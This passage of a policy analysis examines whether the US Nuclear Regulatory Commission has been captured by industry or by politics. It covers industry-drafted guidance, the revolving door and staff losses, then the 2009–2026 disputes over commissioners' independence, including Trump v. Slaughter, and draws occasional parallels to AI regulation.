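Licensees gained from a relatively cheap solution, but the public also gained because plants bought emergency equipment they had lacked. The industry exerted its influence by drafting the guidance. The order covered more than the task force had recommended, so protection grew by that measure, but it shrank for the distribution system. Lyman, citing the NRC's record of a public meeting on 24 April, wrote that the staff had wanted the guidance to cover loss of that system from the start of the event, and that NEI's representatives "balked". Five weeks later the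 staff endorsed a draft that contained NEI's assumption.

That is stronger evidence of industry influence than the evidence from the 1998 budget threat, but it has gaps. Bloom told the committee that the assumption about battery power came from a steering committee at the beginning. He probably meant the NRC's own, though the industry also had one and the two held joint meetings. The staff could also point to the direct connections as a backup if the distribution system failed. NEI probably won a concession here, but a single concession doesn't amount to regulatory capture, and much of the rest of the order moved in the opposite direction.

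NEI had left out the possibility that an earthquake might break an upstream dam and flood a plant that the same earthquake had just damaged. Stetkar worried most that there would be "an awful lot of reluctance" to change once companies had bought equipment, trained operators and written procedures. Bloom replied that companies already knew they might have to move equipment after the NRC's review of flood and earthquake risks. When the NRC revised its guidance, one commenter asked it to treat plants already approved under the first version as compliant. The NRC's *Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis External Events* (2018) announced new guidance on re-evaluated earthquake risks, but in 2019 the commissioners voted for a permanent rule without a duty to protect against the re-evaluated risks.

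### When the NRC has its own text

NRC staff wrote the first guidance document for a companion order on instruments in spent-fuel pools. NEI then incorporated the staff's text into its own version, which the NRC proposed to endorse with exceptions.

In computer security, the NRC went further and published a complete alternative to the industry's guidance. Of these examples, computer security is the most similar to AI, because attackers adapt and software keeps changing. Under rule 10 CFR 73.54, issued in March 2009, reactor licensees must provide high assurance that they can protect the computers and networks that matter for safety, security and emergency response. Each licensee had to submit a security plan by November 2009.

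The NRC published its own guide to writing a cybersecurity plan, Regulatory Guide 5.71, in January 2010. It contains a model plan and a long list of controls, such as limits on who can log in to a system. The staff adapted these controls from the federal government's general computer-security standards. NEI had been developing a competing guide, NEI 08-09, which had its own model plan and a list of controls based on the same standards. In May 2010 the staff accepted the sixth revision of NEI 08-09, except for its definition of "cyber attack". NEI supplied a new definition, which the staff accepted in June. Most plants based their plans on NEI's text.

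Because the NRC had a rival text, its staff could compare NEI's draft with a full statement of what they wanted, which makes omissions much easier to notice. They could also reject the draft without leaving plants with no method to follow. Once the NRC approved a plant's plan, it made the plan a condition of the licence, so a company that had chosen NEI's template voluntarily could face enforcement for departing from it.

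The industry clearly wrote the text that most plants used, which gave it a single familiar template. But the NRC's own guide is an unusually good benchmark for that text, and the two documents were close in 2010. Later events give more support to the claim that regulation shifted towards the industry. NEI wrote a further guide, NEI 13-10, that let plants apply fewer controls to less important digital equipment, and the NRC staff accepted it. In 2014 NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule itself. The petition was an open request that the NRC could refuse, and trimming controls on minor devices may be sensible when a plant has hundreds of them. Calling this capture would require evidence that the dropped controls protected the public.

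### Is the practice worth its risks?

The best argument for letting industry draft guidance is that companies know things the regulator doesn't. At the June 2012 meeting, a committee member asked Bowman which consensus standard covered portable generators. Bowman said he would have to look it up, and later doubted that the fire-protection codes he had in mind would fit. NEI could ask the companies that buy and run these generators. A shared guide also lets inspectors apply the same expectations at every plant, whereas frontier AI developers each write their own safety framework.

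Endorsing guidance written by industry is also fast. The NRC issued its final guidance less than six months after the order. For a later revision of the same guide, which accompanied the permanent rule, the NRC planned on sixteen months between receiving NEI's text and sending the final rule to the commissioners. Under the 2012 deadline, however, Stetkar said that revisions were coming out faster than he could read them, and a member of the public would have found it even harder to keep up.

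The main argument against the practice is that whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else discusses. Staff who start from NEI's draft tend to look for errors in it instead of asking what a plant needs, and omissions are harder to notice than errors. When Stetkar raised fires and floods set off by earthquakes, Bloom admitted, "We didn't consider it", while Bowman said the task force had assigned those hazards to a separate study. Either way, companies were about to spend money on a plan that left them out. Bowman also said the staff had accepted some wording they would have written differently, because the differences weren't substantive. That is reasonable for any one sentence, but someone has to judge each time what counts as substantive, and under a deadline it is easier to accept the existing wording.

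In 2012 the NRC staff could reject NEI's draft guide in whole or in part. The order was already in force, so rejecting the draft would not have delayed the plants' duty to comply. Bloom told the committee that NEI would have "one more shot" and that the staff would list any remaining disagreements as exceptions in the final guidance. In a later draft regulatory guide, the NRC added its own advice on matters that NEI's text didn't cover.

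These powers help only if someone at the regulator can spot what a draft leaves out. In June 2012 the advisory committee, whose remit the NRC has since narrowed, did much of that work. Stetkar, who found several of the gaps, mentioned during the meeting that he had been a plant operator and shift supervisor.

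## NRC staff and commissioners who come from the industry or leave for it

Stetkar's years as a plant operator probably helped him find the gaps in NEI's draft, but anyone who thinks a regulator should keep its distance from the industry would see that experience as a drawback. The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, raises two worries. People who come from industry may bring its assumptions and friendships, and people who hope to leave for industry may go easy on a future employer. A rule that addresses one worry may do nothing about the other.

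### Where commissioners come from

For a magazine of the American Nuclear Society, Geiger reviewed the careers of all 42 people who had served as commissioners by August 2026. He gives the share who had worked in the nuclear industry as 19 per cent in his table and 21 per cent in his text. That is the difference between eight and nine commissioners, so one borderline career may explain the discrepancy.

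Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the industry. Matthew Marzano was a reactor operator at Constellation's Braidwood plant. Ho Nieh, the chairman, was vice president of regulatory affairs at Southern Nuclear, and Douglas Weaver held the same title at Holtec and Westinghouse. Of the other 37 people in Geiger's count, only five or six, about 15 per cent, had an industry background.

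Three out of five is a sharp rise, but it is only three people, and their jobs were quite different. An operator runs a reactor, while a vice president of regulatory affairs manages the company's dealings with the NRC, which is closer to what critics of the revolving door have in mind. Nieh, who held the second kind of job, had also spent more than 20 years in various NRC jobs before he left for industry, and he is the first former resident inspector to become a commissioner. Presidents of both parties contributed to the increase. President Biden nominated Marzano, and President Trump nominated the other two.

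Geiger warns that nobody has linked any of these backgrounds to how well a commissioner did the job, and that no objective ranking of commissioners exists. One of his categories combines trade associations with non-governmental organisations, so it would include both a former NEI lobbyist and a former anti-nuclear campaigner. He also counts only what people did before they joined the commission and leaves out what they did after leaving it, which worries critics more.

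### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

The best-documented case of a commissioner leaving for the industry is Jeffrey Merrifield's. His term ended in the summer of 2007, a good time for someone who knew the agency to look for work because the NRC was expecting at least 20 applications for new reactors.

In 2006 Merrifield hired a Philadelphia lawyer to look for job openings for him, and he told Bloomberg that there was a "Chinese wall" between them. This account comes from POGO (2007), a letter from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asking NRC chairman Dale Klein to investigate. The wall had a legal purpose, because under federal ethics rules an official whose agent is approaching companies has to stay out of their business only once the agent tells him which companies they are.

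The NRC's Inspector General found that Merrifield stopped working through the lawyer in his last two months and contacted companies himself, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bush Nuclear Regulator Contacted Potential Employers With Business Before Agency*. In the two months before he accepted a job that the Shaw Group, a construction company, had created for him, he voted to approve China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, in which Shaw had a financial interest. In the same period he voted to change the criteria for emergency cooling systems in a way that would benefit Westinghouse, of which Shaw owned 20 per cent.

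POGO later obtained hundreds of pages from the investigation. By its account, Merrifield disregarded advice from the NRC's general counsel and voted on matters that "could have potentially" benefited Shaw, Westinghouse and General Electric while he was negotiating with them. He did not document his recusal from commission business, largely because a freedom-of-information request could then have made his job search public. At an NRC conference in 2007 he asked the chief executive of a licensee why the executive had not contacted him with a job offer, which Klein thought "possibly inappropriate". Still without an offer, he asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General Electric, and POGO says the chief executive did so.

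The Inspector General referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute. Merrifield joined Shaw as a vice president 12 days after his term ended, and told the Washington Post that his job search had no effect on his decisions as a commissioner. The NRC denied one of POGO's records requests outright, and POGO appealed. Much of the public detail therefore comes through POGO, which made the original complaint, although it drew on the Inspector General's documents.

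Merrifield clearly gained a job, but it is much less clear whether any policy changed. He had one vote on a commission of up to five members, and the wording "could have potentially" falls well short of a finding that a company got something it would otherwise have been refused. The initiative also seems to have come mostly from him. Carpenter and Moss look for an industry that sets out to steer its regulator, whereas Merrifield was pursuing companies, at least one of which had not approached him. Exelon's chief executive did help him, though, and Shaw did create a post. A company can reward a helpful official afterwards without any prior agreement, so there may be nothing for an investigator to find.

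The case is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not show that the industry had captured the NRC. It may have done harm beyond the two votes, because other officials could see that a commissioner had ignored his agency's lawyers and gone straight to the job he wanted.

### What the ethics rules forbid and what they allow

Most of the rules that apply to the NRC cover the whole federal government. The limits on owning nuclear shares are the NRC's own.

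| Stage | Rule | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving from industry | For a year, an official normally stays out of cases involving a former employer | Work on general rules that affect the former employer along with everyone else |
| Owning shares | Commissioners, many staff, and their spouses and minor children may not hold securities on an NRC list | Diversified funds that hold the same shares |
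| Looking for a job | A criminal law bars officials from matters affecting the finances of a company with which they are negotiating | Staying in office and deciding everything else |
| After leaving | Former officials may never represent anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on personally | Advising a new employer in private, even on that case |
| After leaving a senior post | For a year, former senior officials may not contact their old agency to influence it | Taking a job with a licensee immediately |

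The rules in the last two rows restrict contacts but not the choice of employer. Merrifield could lawfully start at Shaw after 12 days. For a year he could not lobby his former colleagues on Shaw's behalf, but he could tell Shaw's engineers what the commissioners cared about and which questions the staff would ask. That knowledge is a large part of a former commissioner's value to a company.

Congress has since dealt with one weakness the case exposed. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, senior officials must tell their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. The notice does not go to the public, so outsiders still depend on someone inside the agency to act on it.

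Enforcement falls largely to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which investigated both Merrifield and the Davis-Besse decision. Its cases also include NRC employees who owned prohibited securities, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut the office's funds by 24.2 per cent, three times the proposed cut to the NRC as a whole, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

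Rules about joining and leaving the NRC also do little about people who belong to both sides at once. The NRC relies on part-time advisers who keep their other positions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that two of the 13 members of a committee on medical isotopes also held leadership positions in an outside organisation that promoted the interests of regulated users. The organisation was opposing a petition for a new rule that the committee was reviewing. The Inspector General called this an appearance of a conflict of interest, which does not mean the two members changed the committee's advice.

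Stricter rules would make it harder for the NRC to recruit. Nuclear engineers have few kinds of employer, mainly utilities, reactor designers, national laboratories, the Navy and the NRC, so a long ban on industry work after leaving the NRC would be a good reason never to join it. The same goes for AI institutes that recruit from frontier developers.

### Inspectors stationed at the plants

Resident inspectors can grow close to a licensee without changing jobs. Each plant typically has two, according to the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). They live nearby and see the plant's managers nearly every working day. NRC rules require the licensee to give them a rent-free office on site and the same access as its own employees.

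The NRC's main protection is a limit on how long resident inspectors stay at one site, normally seven years. An inspector in her sixth year knows which pumps have failed before and which managers tend to play down problems, while her replacement has to learn this from scratch. The limit balances the value of that knowledge against the risk that she stops noticing what she sees every day. The Inspector General's 2025 report covered a case about inconsistent NRC guidance on resident inspectors.

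Visiting inspectors are another protection, because they bring special expertise and have not had years of daily contact with a plant's staff. Nilsen saw an internal NRC document that proposed cutting total annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. Officials told her that resident inspectors would not be affected, so the cut would fall on visiting inspectors. The NRC would then rely more on the inspectors with the closest ties to each plant and on the plants' own reports. One NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems.

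### Losing staff faster than replacing them

The number of people leaving the NRC has become as much of a worry as where they go. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement.

Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that plays down the losses, gives more of GAO's figures. The headcount fell from 2,957 to 2,477, as about 740 people left and 270 joined. The NRC dismissed only four people. Attrition rose from 7.6 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year to 12.4 per cent in 2025. In June 2025 the NRC projected 291 departures, or 10.8 per cent.

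A federal hiring freeze stopped the agency from replacing people, and retirees may never work again, so most of this staff loss isn't the revolving door in the usual sense. But a retired engineer can also become a consultant to a licensee, and a count of retirements doesn't separate consultants from people who stopped working. NRC officials and most of the outsiders GAO interviewed said, however, that competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years.

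In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress tried to help the NRC compete for staff by letting it hire people directly, pay them more flexibly, and award bonuses for hiring and performance. By July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, about $18,600 each, but according to GAO it had not used the other two powers. The NRC has separately reported 27 direct hires since October 2024, but if GAO is right, it must have made them under some other authority.

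NRC officials told GAO they were waiting mainly because the agency had only recently finished a reorganisation and wanted first to work out which skills it lacked, using a new planning tool. The agency has delayed that tool several times and now expects to finish it by the end of 2026. The NRC also had no measures for judging whether the new powers were helping it hire and keep people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already found that the agency had not checked whether its existing recruitment and retention incentives worked.

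According to GAO, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, "most stakeholders and NRC officials" were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety or to review applications on time. GAO did not conclude that the NRC had become unsafe. Some evidence supports the officials' and stakeholders' confidence. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Officials expect new working methods to reduce staffing needs by about 300 full-time posts, which would offset more than half of the net loss of staff. The NRC also has reason to be wary of hiring early, because it grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 in preparation for new reactors, and most of the applications did not lead to new reactors.

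Commissioner Bradley Crowell is less confident. He told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had been meeting its ambitious deadlines "in a one-at-a-time framework", and that handling several applications for different technologies at once would be harder, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. He also doubted that the agency would have the right skills for some of the advanced designs. GAO thought it was too soon to assess whether the new methods had made up for the lost staff. The BWRX-300 review is good evidence of speed but little evidence of whether reviewers missed anything, which may not become clear until the reactor has run for years.

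A government-wide freeze and individual decisions to retire explain most of the shrinkage, so it does not amount to capture. But it can make the NRC easier to influence. Without its most experienced reviewers, the agency has to take more of a licensee's analysis on trust, and the people it most needs to keep are also the industry's top choices to hire.

### Whether the revolving door softens regulators

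No comparable study follows NRC staff through their careers, so the best evidence comes from other regulators. That evidence is less damning and less consistent than the Merrifield case might suggest.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested two opposite predictions about how the prospect of a private-sector job affects lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. A lawyer who wants a job at a private firm might go easy on its clients, or she might fight harder to show the skill that private firms pay for. The researchers traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the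 SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

The results mostly fitted the second prediction. Lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than their colleagues, although the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The study compares careers after the fact, so it can't rule out that those firms hired lawyers who were already tough. Either way, the prospect of a private job did not make SEC lawyers lenient in general.

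Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office, by contrast, granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other likely employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The difference probably arises because defence law firms want to hire people who have won hard cases, while companies applying for patents benefit from lenient examiners.

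The most useful study of people who arrive from industry is an older one, *In and Out of the Revolving Door*. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) surveyed nursing-home inspectors in Australia and separated three attitudes that are often lumped together as "capture": identifying with the industry, sympathising with the practical problems of meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector could have one without the others. These attitudes were only weakly linked to an inspector's career, and Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on what kind of person she is. Nursing homes are far simpler than reactors, and the attitudes inspectors report may not match what they do on a visit. Still, the study gives little reason to keep former plant operators out of the NRC.

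The evidence on staff who leave for industry calls for more caution. An NRC reviewer who hopes to work for a reactor company is more like a patent examiner than an SEC lawyer, because the likely employer is an applicant. But reactor reviews involve whole teams and the NRC publishes its safety evaluations, so a single reviewer has much less room to do a favour than a patent examiner working alone. Companies also pay for people who know how to get a design through a demanding review, which gives reviewers some reason to be demanding.

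Commissioners and resident inspectors are more exposed. A commissioner casts a personal vote, as Merrifield did, and a resident inspector can decide alone whether to record a problem. A federal examiner who has recently served as a bank's senior examiner may not take paid work there for a year, but the general ethics laws contain no such ban for a resident inspector who goes to work for the plant she inspected.

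## Presidents, senators and the NRC's commissioners, 2009 to 2026

Commissioners' votes matter to the politicians who put them in office as well as to the companies that might later employ them. The president nominates commissioners and picks the chairman, and the Senate can reject a nominee or never hold a vote. Congress allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Four disputes between 2009 and 2026 tested these arrangements, and the industry did not always get the result it wanted.

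### Gregory Jaczko and Yucca Mountain

Gregory Jaczko, a physicist, had been science adviser to Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who led the Senate's Democrats. Reid wanted to stop the government from burying the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in his state, and he helped Jaczko get a seat on the commission in 2005. President Obama, who also opposed the project, made Jaczko chairman in May 2009. According to Geiger, many people saw the promotion as part of the effort to end the project.

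The Energy Department tried to withdraw its licence application for the site in 2010, but the NRC's licensing board refused. That October, Jaczko used his control of the budget to tell staff to start closing down their review anyway. Commissioner William Ostendorff asked his colleagues to overrule the chairman, but most declined to vote. The NRC's Inspector General reported in June 2011 that Jaczko had acted within his authority over the budget, but had told some commissioners much less than others about what he intended. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC was breaking the law by not continuing the review while it still had money to do so.

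The design of the chairman's office was part of the trouble. After the Three Mile Island accident, a 1980 reorganisation gave the chairman control over staff, budgets and emergencies. The full commission kept control of policy, and the chairman has to keep it informed. But because the chairman decides what staff work on, he can settle much of the policy before the other commissioners vote.

In October 2011 the other four commissioners wrote to the White House chief of staff, William Daley, with "grave concerns" about Jaczko. They accused him of withholding information from them and bullying senior staff. Two of the four were Democrats, and Obama had nominated three of them. Daley replied in December that the disagreements had not impaired the NRC's safety work, and Obama kept Jaczko as chairman. Jaczko announced his resignation in May 2012, about a month before the Inspector General published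 a second report. It described more than 15 occasions when his behaviour towards executives and commissioners did not support an open working environment.

In his memoir, *Confessions of a Rogue Nuclear Regulator* (2019), Jaczko instead blames the industry and its allies in Congress, who he says turned on him because he pressed for safety improvements after Fukushima. Some evidence supports his account. In February 2012 he cast the only vote against licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, because the owner had made no binding commitment to the post-Fukushima changes. The staff of Representative Edward Markey, for whom Jaczko had once worked, had reviewed the commissioners' emails and concluded that the other four had tried to delay those changes.

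But the same four commissioners were in office in March 2012 when the NRC issued its main post-Fukushima orders, including the one on backup equipment. Career staff also complained to the Inspector General about Jaczko's conduct, and they had no obvious reason to act on the industry's behalf. His successor, Allison Macfarlane, was a geologist who had written critically about Yucca Mountain, so if the industry did engineer his departure, it gained little. The Yucca decision itself is a clear case of political control against the industry's wishes, since utilities had paid for decades into a federal fund for a waste repository and wanted it built.

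### The vote of January 2019

After Fukushima, the NRC made every plant recalculate its earthquake and flood risks with modern methods, and some of the new estimates were higher than the plants had been designed for. In December 2016 the staff sent the commissioners the final draft of a permanent rule on backup equipment, which would have required plants to protect that equipment against earthquakes and floods as severe as the new estimates. The commissioners took two years to decide, and on 24 January 2019 they voted 3–2 to approve the rule without that requirement.

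Republicans Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority. They argued that the staff had not justified the extra requirement under the backfit rule, and that the NRC could still make demands of individual plants where the new estimates warranted them. Jeff Baran, a Democrat, and Stephen Burns, an independent, dissented. Baran objected that plants would need to prepare only for hazards at levels typically estimated decades earlier. His objection is hard to answer on engineering grounds, because a pump destroyed by a flood cannot be used afterward. The majority's argument was about law and cost. By then many plants had checked their equipment against the new estimates at the staff's request, so the vote mostly removed a duty that inspectors could have enforced.

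President Trump had influenced this result through ordinary appointments. He made Svinicki chairman in January 2017 and nominated Caputo and Wright, who joined in 2018. When the staff submitted the draft, Burns and Baran were two of the three commissioners, so a prompt vote might have gone the other way.

This is the best candidate for capture among the four episodes. Licensees gained, the staff's draft provides a benchmark, and the change has lasted. Caputo had earlier worked for Exelon, but a former job is at most a motive, and the backfit rule gave the majority a respectable legal reason. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the industry acted to bring about the vote, but the public record of the vote shows a disagreement largely along party lines.

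### The Senate and Jeff Baran

The Senate often confirms NRC commissioners in batches, so that each party gets someone it wants. In June 2012 it confirmed Macfarlane together with Svinicki, whom Reid had opposed. In May 2018 it confirmed Baran, Caputo and Wright on the same day.

Baran's term ended on 30 June 2023, and President Biden nominated him for another. Republicans on the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, led by Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, opposed him, as did Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the same state. They thought he had voted too often against changes that would make licensing easier. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, also campaigned against him. His defenders said that he took safety seriously and that the Senate had confirmed him before. The full Senate, where Democrats had a majority of one or two, never voted on the nomination.

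That was enough to force Baran out, because an NRC commissioner has to leave when the term expires, while some other federal commissioners may stay until a successor arrives. His protection against removal was intact but did not help him. His seat stayed empty until Matthew Marzano filled it in January 2025. In the meantime, the commission had two members from each party and could deadlock.

This was political control, because senators used a constitutional power in public and gave their reasons. The loudest campaigners wanted more reactors built but did not own any. Reactor companies probably welcomed the result, but that does not show that they caused it. The effect on other commissioners may matter more than the empty seat. A commissioner who hopes for a second term now knows that a record of dissent can end her career at the NRC, as it ended Baran's.

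### Executive Order 14300 and the dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. He argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the harm of having too few reactors. He ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with proposed rules within nine months and final rules within 18. The order also set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on new reactors and 12 months for deciding whether to keep old ones running. It called for the fee limits, the smaller advisory committee and a faster route for designs that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

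Three weeks later Trump became the first president to dismiss a sitting commissioner when he removed Christopher Hanson, whom he had replaced as chairman in January. Hanson had four years of his term left. He said the president had given no cause, and a White House spokeswoman said organisations are more effective when their leaders work towards the same goals.

Caputo resigned at the end of July, leaving Wright, Bradley Crowell and Marzano, the minimum for a quorum. Two of the three were Democrats whom Biden had nominated. For the next four months the quorum rule probably protected both Democrats better than the removal statute did, because if Trump had dismissed either of them, the commission could not have voted on his reforms. Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver joined in December 2025, and Trump made Nieh chairman on 8 January 2026.

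The NRC worked fast under the order, producing more than 20 draft rules by August 2026, by Geiger's count. It was also reconsidering the principle, in force since 1971, that plants should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But it missed the order's nine-month deadline for proposing rules, which fell in February 2026, with its overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported that proposal's publication in September. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the November rule on licensing hearings omits the NRC's earlier proposal to make objectors argue the merits of their case before the agency had decided whether to hear it.

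The faster route for tested designs has caused the most suspicion. In July 2025 Politico's E&E News reported that a representative of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had told NRC leaders that the agency would be expected to "rubber stamp" such designs. The final guidance of November 2026 is milder. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes it as a voluntary roadmap for applicants who want to build on an earlier government authorisation. The suspicion will be tested by whether NRC reviewers ever reject a design that another department has passed.

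The evidence that industry capture lay behind the order is suggestive but incomplete. The chief executives of Constellation, which now owns Exelon's reactors, and Oklo, a start-up, were with Trump when he signed it. The NRC had rejected Oklo's first licence application in 2022, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sat on the company's board. Another start-up, Last Energy, had joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC over its power to license very small reactors. There is more evidence of industry action here than for the 2019 vote, and the people who wanted the change had access to the president, but this doesn't show who asked for which provision. Trump also had political reasons of his own, including the electricity demand of data centres, and established plant owners stood to gain much less than start-ups from quick approvals for new designs. The order is political control in a direction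 that part of the industry had been lobbying for.

### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* still governed removal protection. It allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will, because the Court considered their work partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on that precedent in creating dozens of agencies.

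The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter had brought the case after Trump dismissed her from the FTC without stating a cause. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use it act on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them. Roberts held that the FTC does executive work when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house and sues in federal court.

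The decision applies directly only to the FTC, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. It left three possible exceptions:

- The Federal Reserve, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control.
- Specialist courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.
- Bodies that exercise no executive power, for example those that only gather information for Congress.

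On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported a 5–4 decision that she could stay until the lower courts had finished with her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), however, describes the ruling as upholding the board's removal protection.

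None of the exceptions fits the NRC, which makes binding rules, grants licences, holds hearings on them and fines companies. Geiger writes that the Court affirmed the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. That slightly overstates the holding, because no court has applied it to an NRC commissioner, but a commissioner who sued over being dismissed would now have a very weak case. Critics said the ruling could be used to target the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

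The majority's best argument about capture and politics is that removal protection kept out the president but left more room for Congress, so agencies were never free of politics. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, made the same point when she was a professor. The NRC's history supports him. In 1998, when the commissioners had full removal protection, a single senator with a budget subcommittee could put heavy pressure on the agency. A voter who dislikes what a regulator does can also blame a president more easily than a subcommittee chairman.

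Roberts also cited a 2011 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a member of the majority, in an earlier round of the Yucca Mountain litigation. Kavanaugh had used the case to question *Humphrey's Executor* because the president wanted to stop the project but an independent commission would decide whether it continued. Jaczko's chairmanship shows that the commission had little independence in practice when the president could choose its chairman.

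Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed government functions that Congress had kept at a distance from party politics, beginning with the management of nuclear energy. She argued that the other safeguards in these agencies depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can evade a limit on party membership by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. She pointed to the FTC, which had two members left, neither a Democrat.

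Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that the president now also controls the wide powers to make rules and decide cases that Congress had given independent agencies. Any president is likely to veto a law that takes those powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw what it granted by a simple majority. His remedy is for the courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate. That would create a problem for a safety regulator like the NRC, whose technical rules rest on this kind of broad delegation.

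### Narrowing the advisory committee

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published its rule cutting back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, as Executive Order 14300 had instructed. A 1957 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act allows the committee up to 15 members and sets no minimum. The NRC chose a minimum of seven, two fewer than have served over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

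The rule ends the committee's automatic review of licence renewals and drops the provision for sending it licence amendments. The NRC also treats some subjects as outside the committee's reviews, including emergency planning beyond the site, threat assessment and physical security. The commissioners may still ask for a review of any subject, but this leaves the committee's role more dependent on whether the people it advises want its advice. If the same arrangement had applied to the 2012 guidance on backup equipment, commissioners in a hurry could have skipped the meeting at which members found gaps in the industry's draft.

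Nieh said that the change would focus the committee's expertise on new and safety-significant questions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it. Nieh and Halnon have a reasonable point about renewals, since the committee has reviewed dozens of similar applications. The NRC expects to save at most about $390,000 a year, less than 0.05% of its budget, so saving money can't be the main reason for the change. A bill that would write the president's instruction into law had passed the House and was waiting in the Senate.

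### "Independence does not mean isolation"

Nieh defended the NRC's relationship with the administration at a Politico conference in June 2026, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). He said that the agency agreed with the administration on licensing reactors faster because demand for electricity was growing, and that the NRC was not compromising on safety.

The law largely supports him. With support from both parties, Congress told the NRC in 2024, before Trump returned to office, to facilitate the use of nuclear power. An agency that ignored that instruction in the name of independence would be substituting its own policy for the legislature's. Nieh has also described "enabling" nuclear power as matching the rules to actual risks, which the NRC said it was doing in 1998 and which reformers of several kinds have long wanted.

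Nieh's phrase has a precedent in the NRC's own *Principles of Good Regulation*, which date from 1991 and include the statement that "independence does not imply isolation". There the point was that the agency should openly seek facts and opinions from licensees and the public. Nieh applied it instead to agreement with the government's energy policy. A regulator can listen to everyone and remain independent, but this is harder when one of the people it listens to can dismiss its leaders.

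Critics worry less about the policy than about what happens when a reactor review goes badly. Crowell told senators in September 2025 that the administration could dismiss him any day. If, in the seventeenth month of an 18-month review, staff developed serious doubts about a design the White House had praised, a commissioner who voted for delay would miss a presidential deadline with nothing to protect her job. She might vote for delay anyway, but the threat of dismissal could influence her without the president ever mentioning the case, leaving no letter or phone call for an Inspector General to find.

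There is no proof that this has happened. Crowell has continued to publicly criticise the loss of experienced staff, most notably before the Senate in May 2026, and Trump has left him in office. His case is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the other commissioners would vote under pressure.

### What five members protect when the president can dismiss them

The NRC still differs from an agency with a single head. Congress built several safeguards into the commission. A president who can dismiss commissioners can bypass most of these safeguards, but doing so has some drawbacks for the president.

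| Safeguard | What it still does | How a president can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than three members from one party | Stops him filling all five seats with his own party | Dismiss the others and leave their seats empty |
| Quorum of three | Stops the commission voting if he dismisses too many | Keep exactly three |
| Fixed five-year terms | Limit how many seats fall vacant at once | Dismiss members early |
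| Senate confirmation | Lets senators refuse or delay a replacement | Work with the members who remain |
| Published votes and dissents | Show the public what a minority objected to | Dismiss the dissenters |

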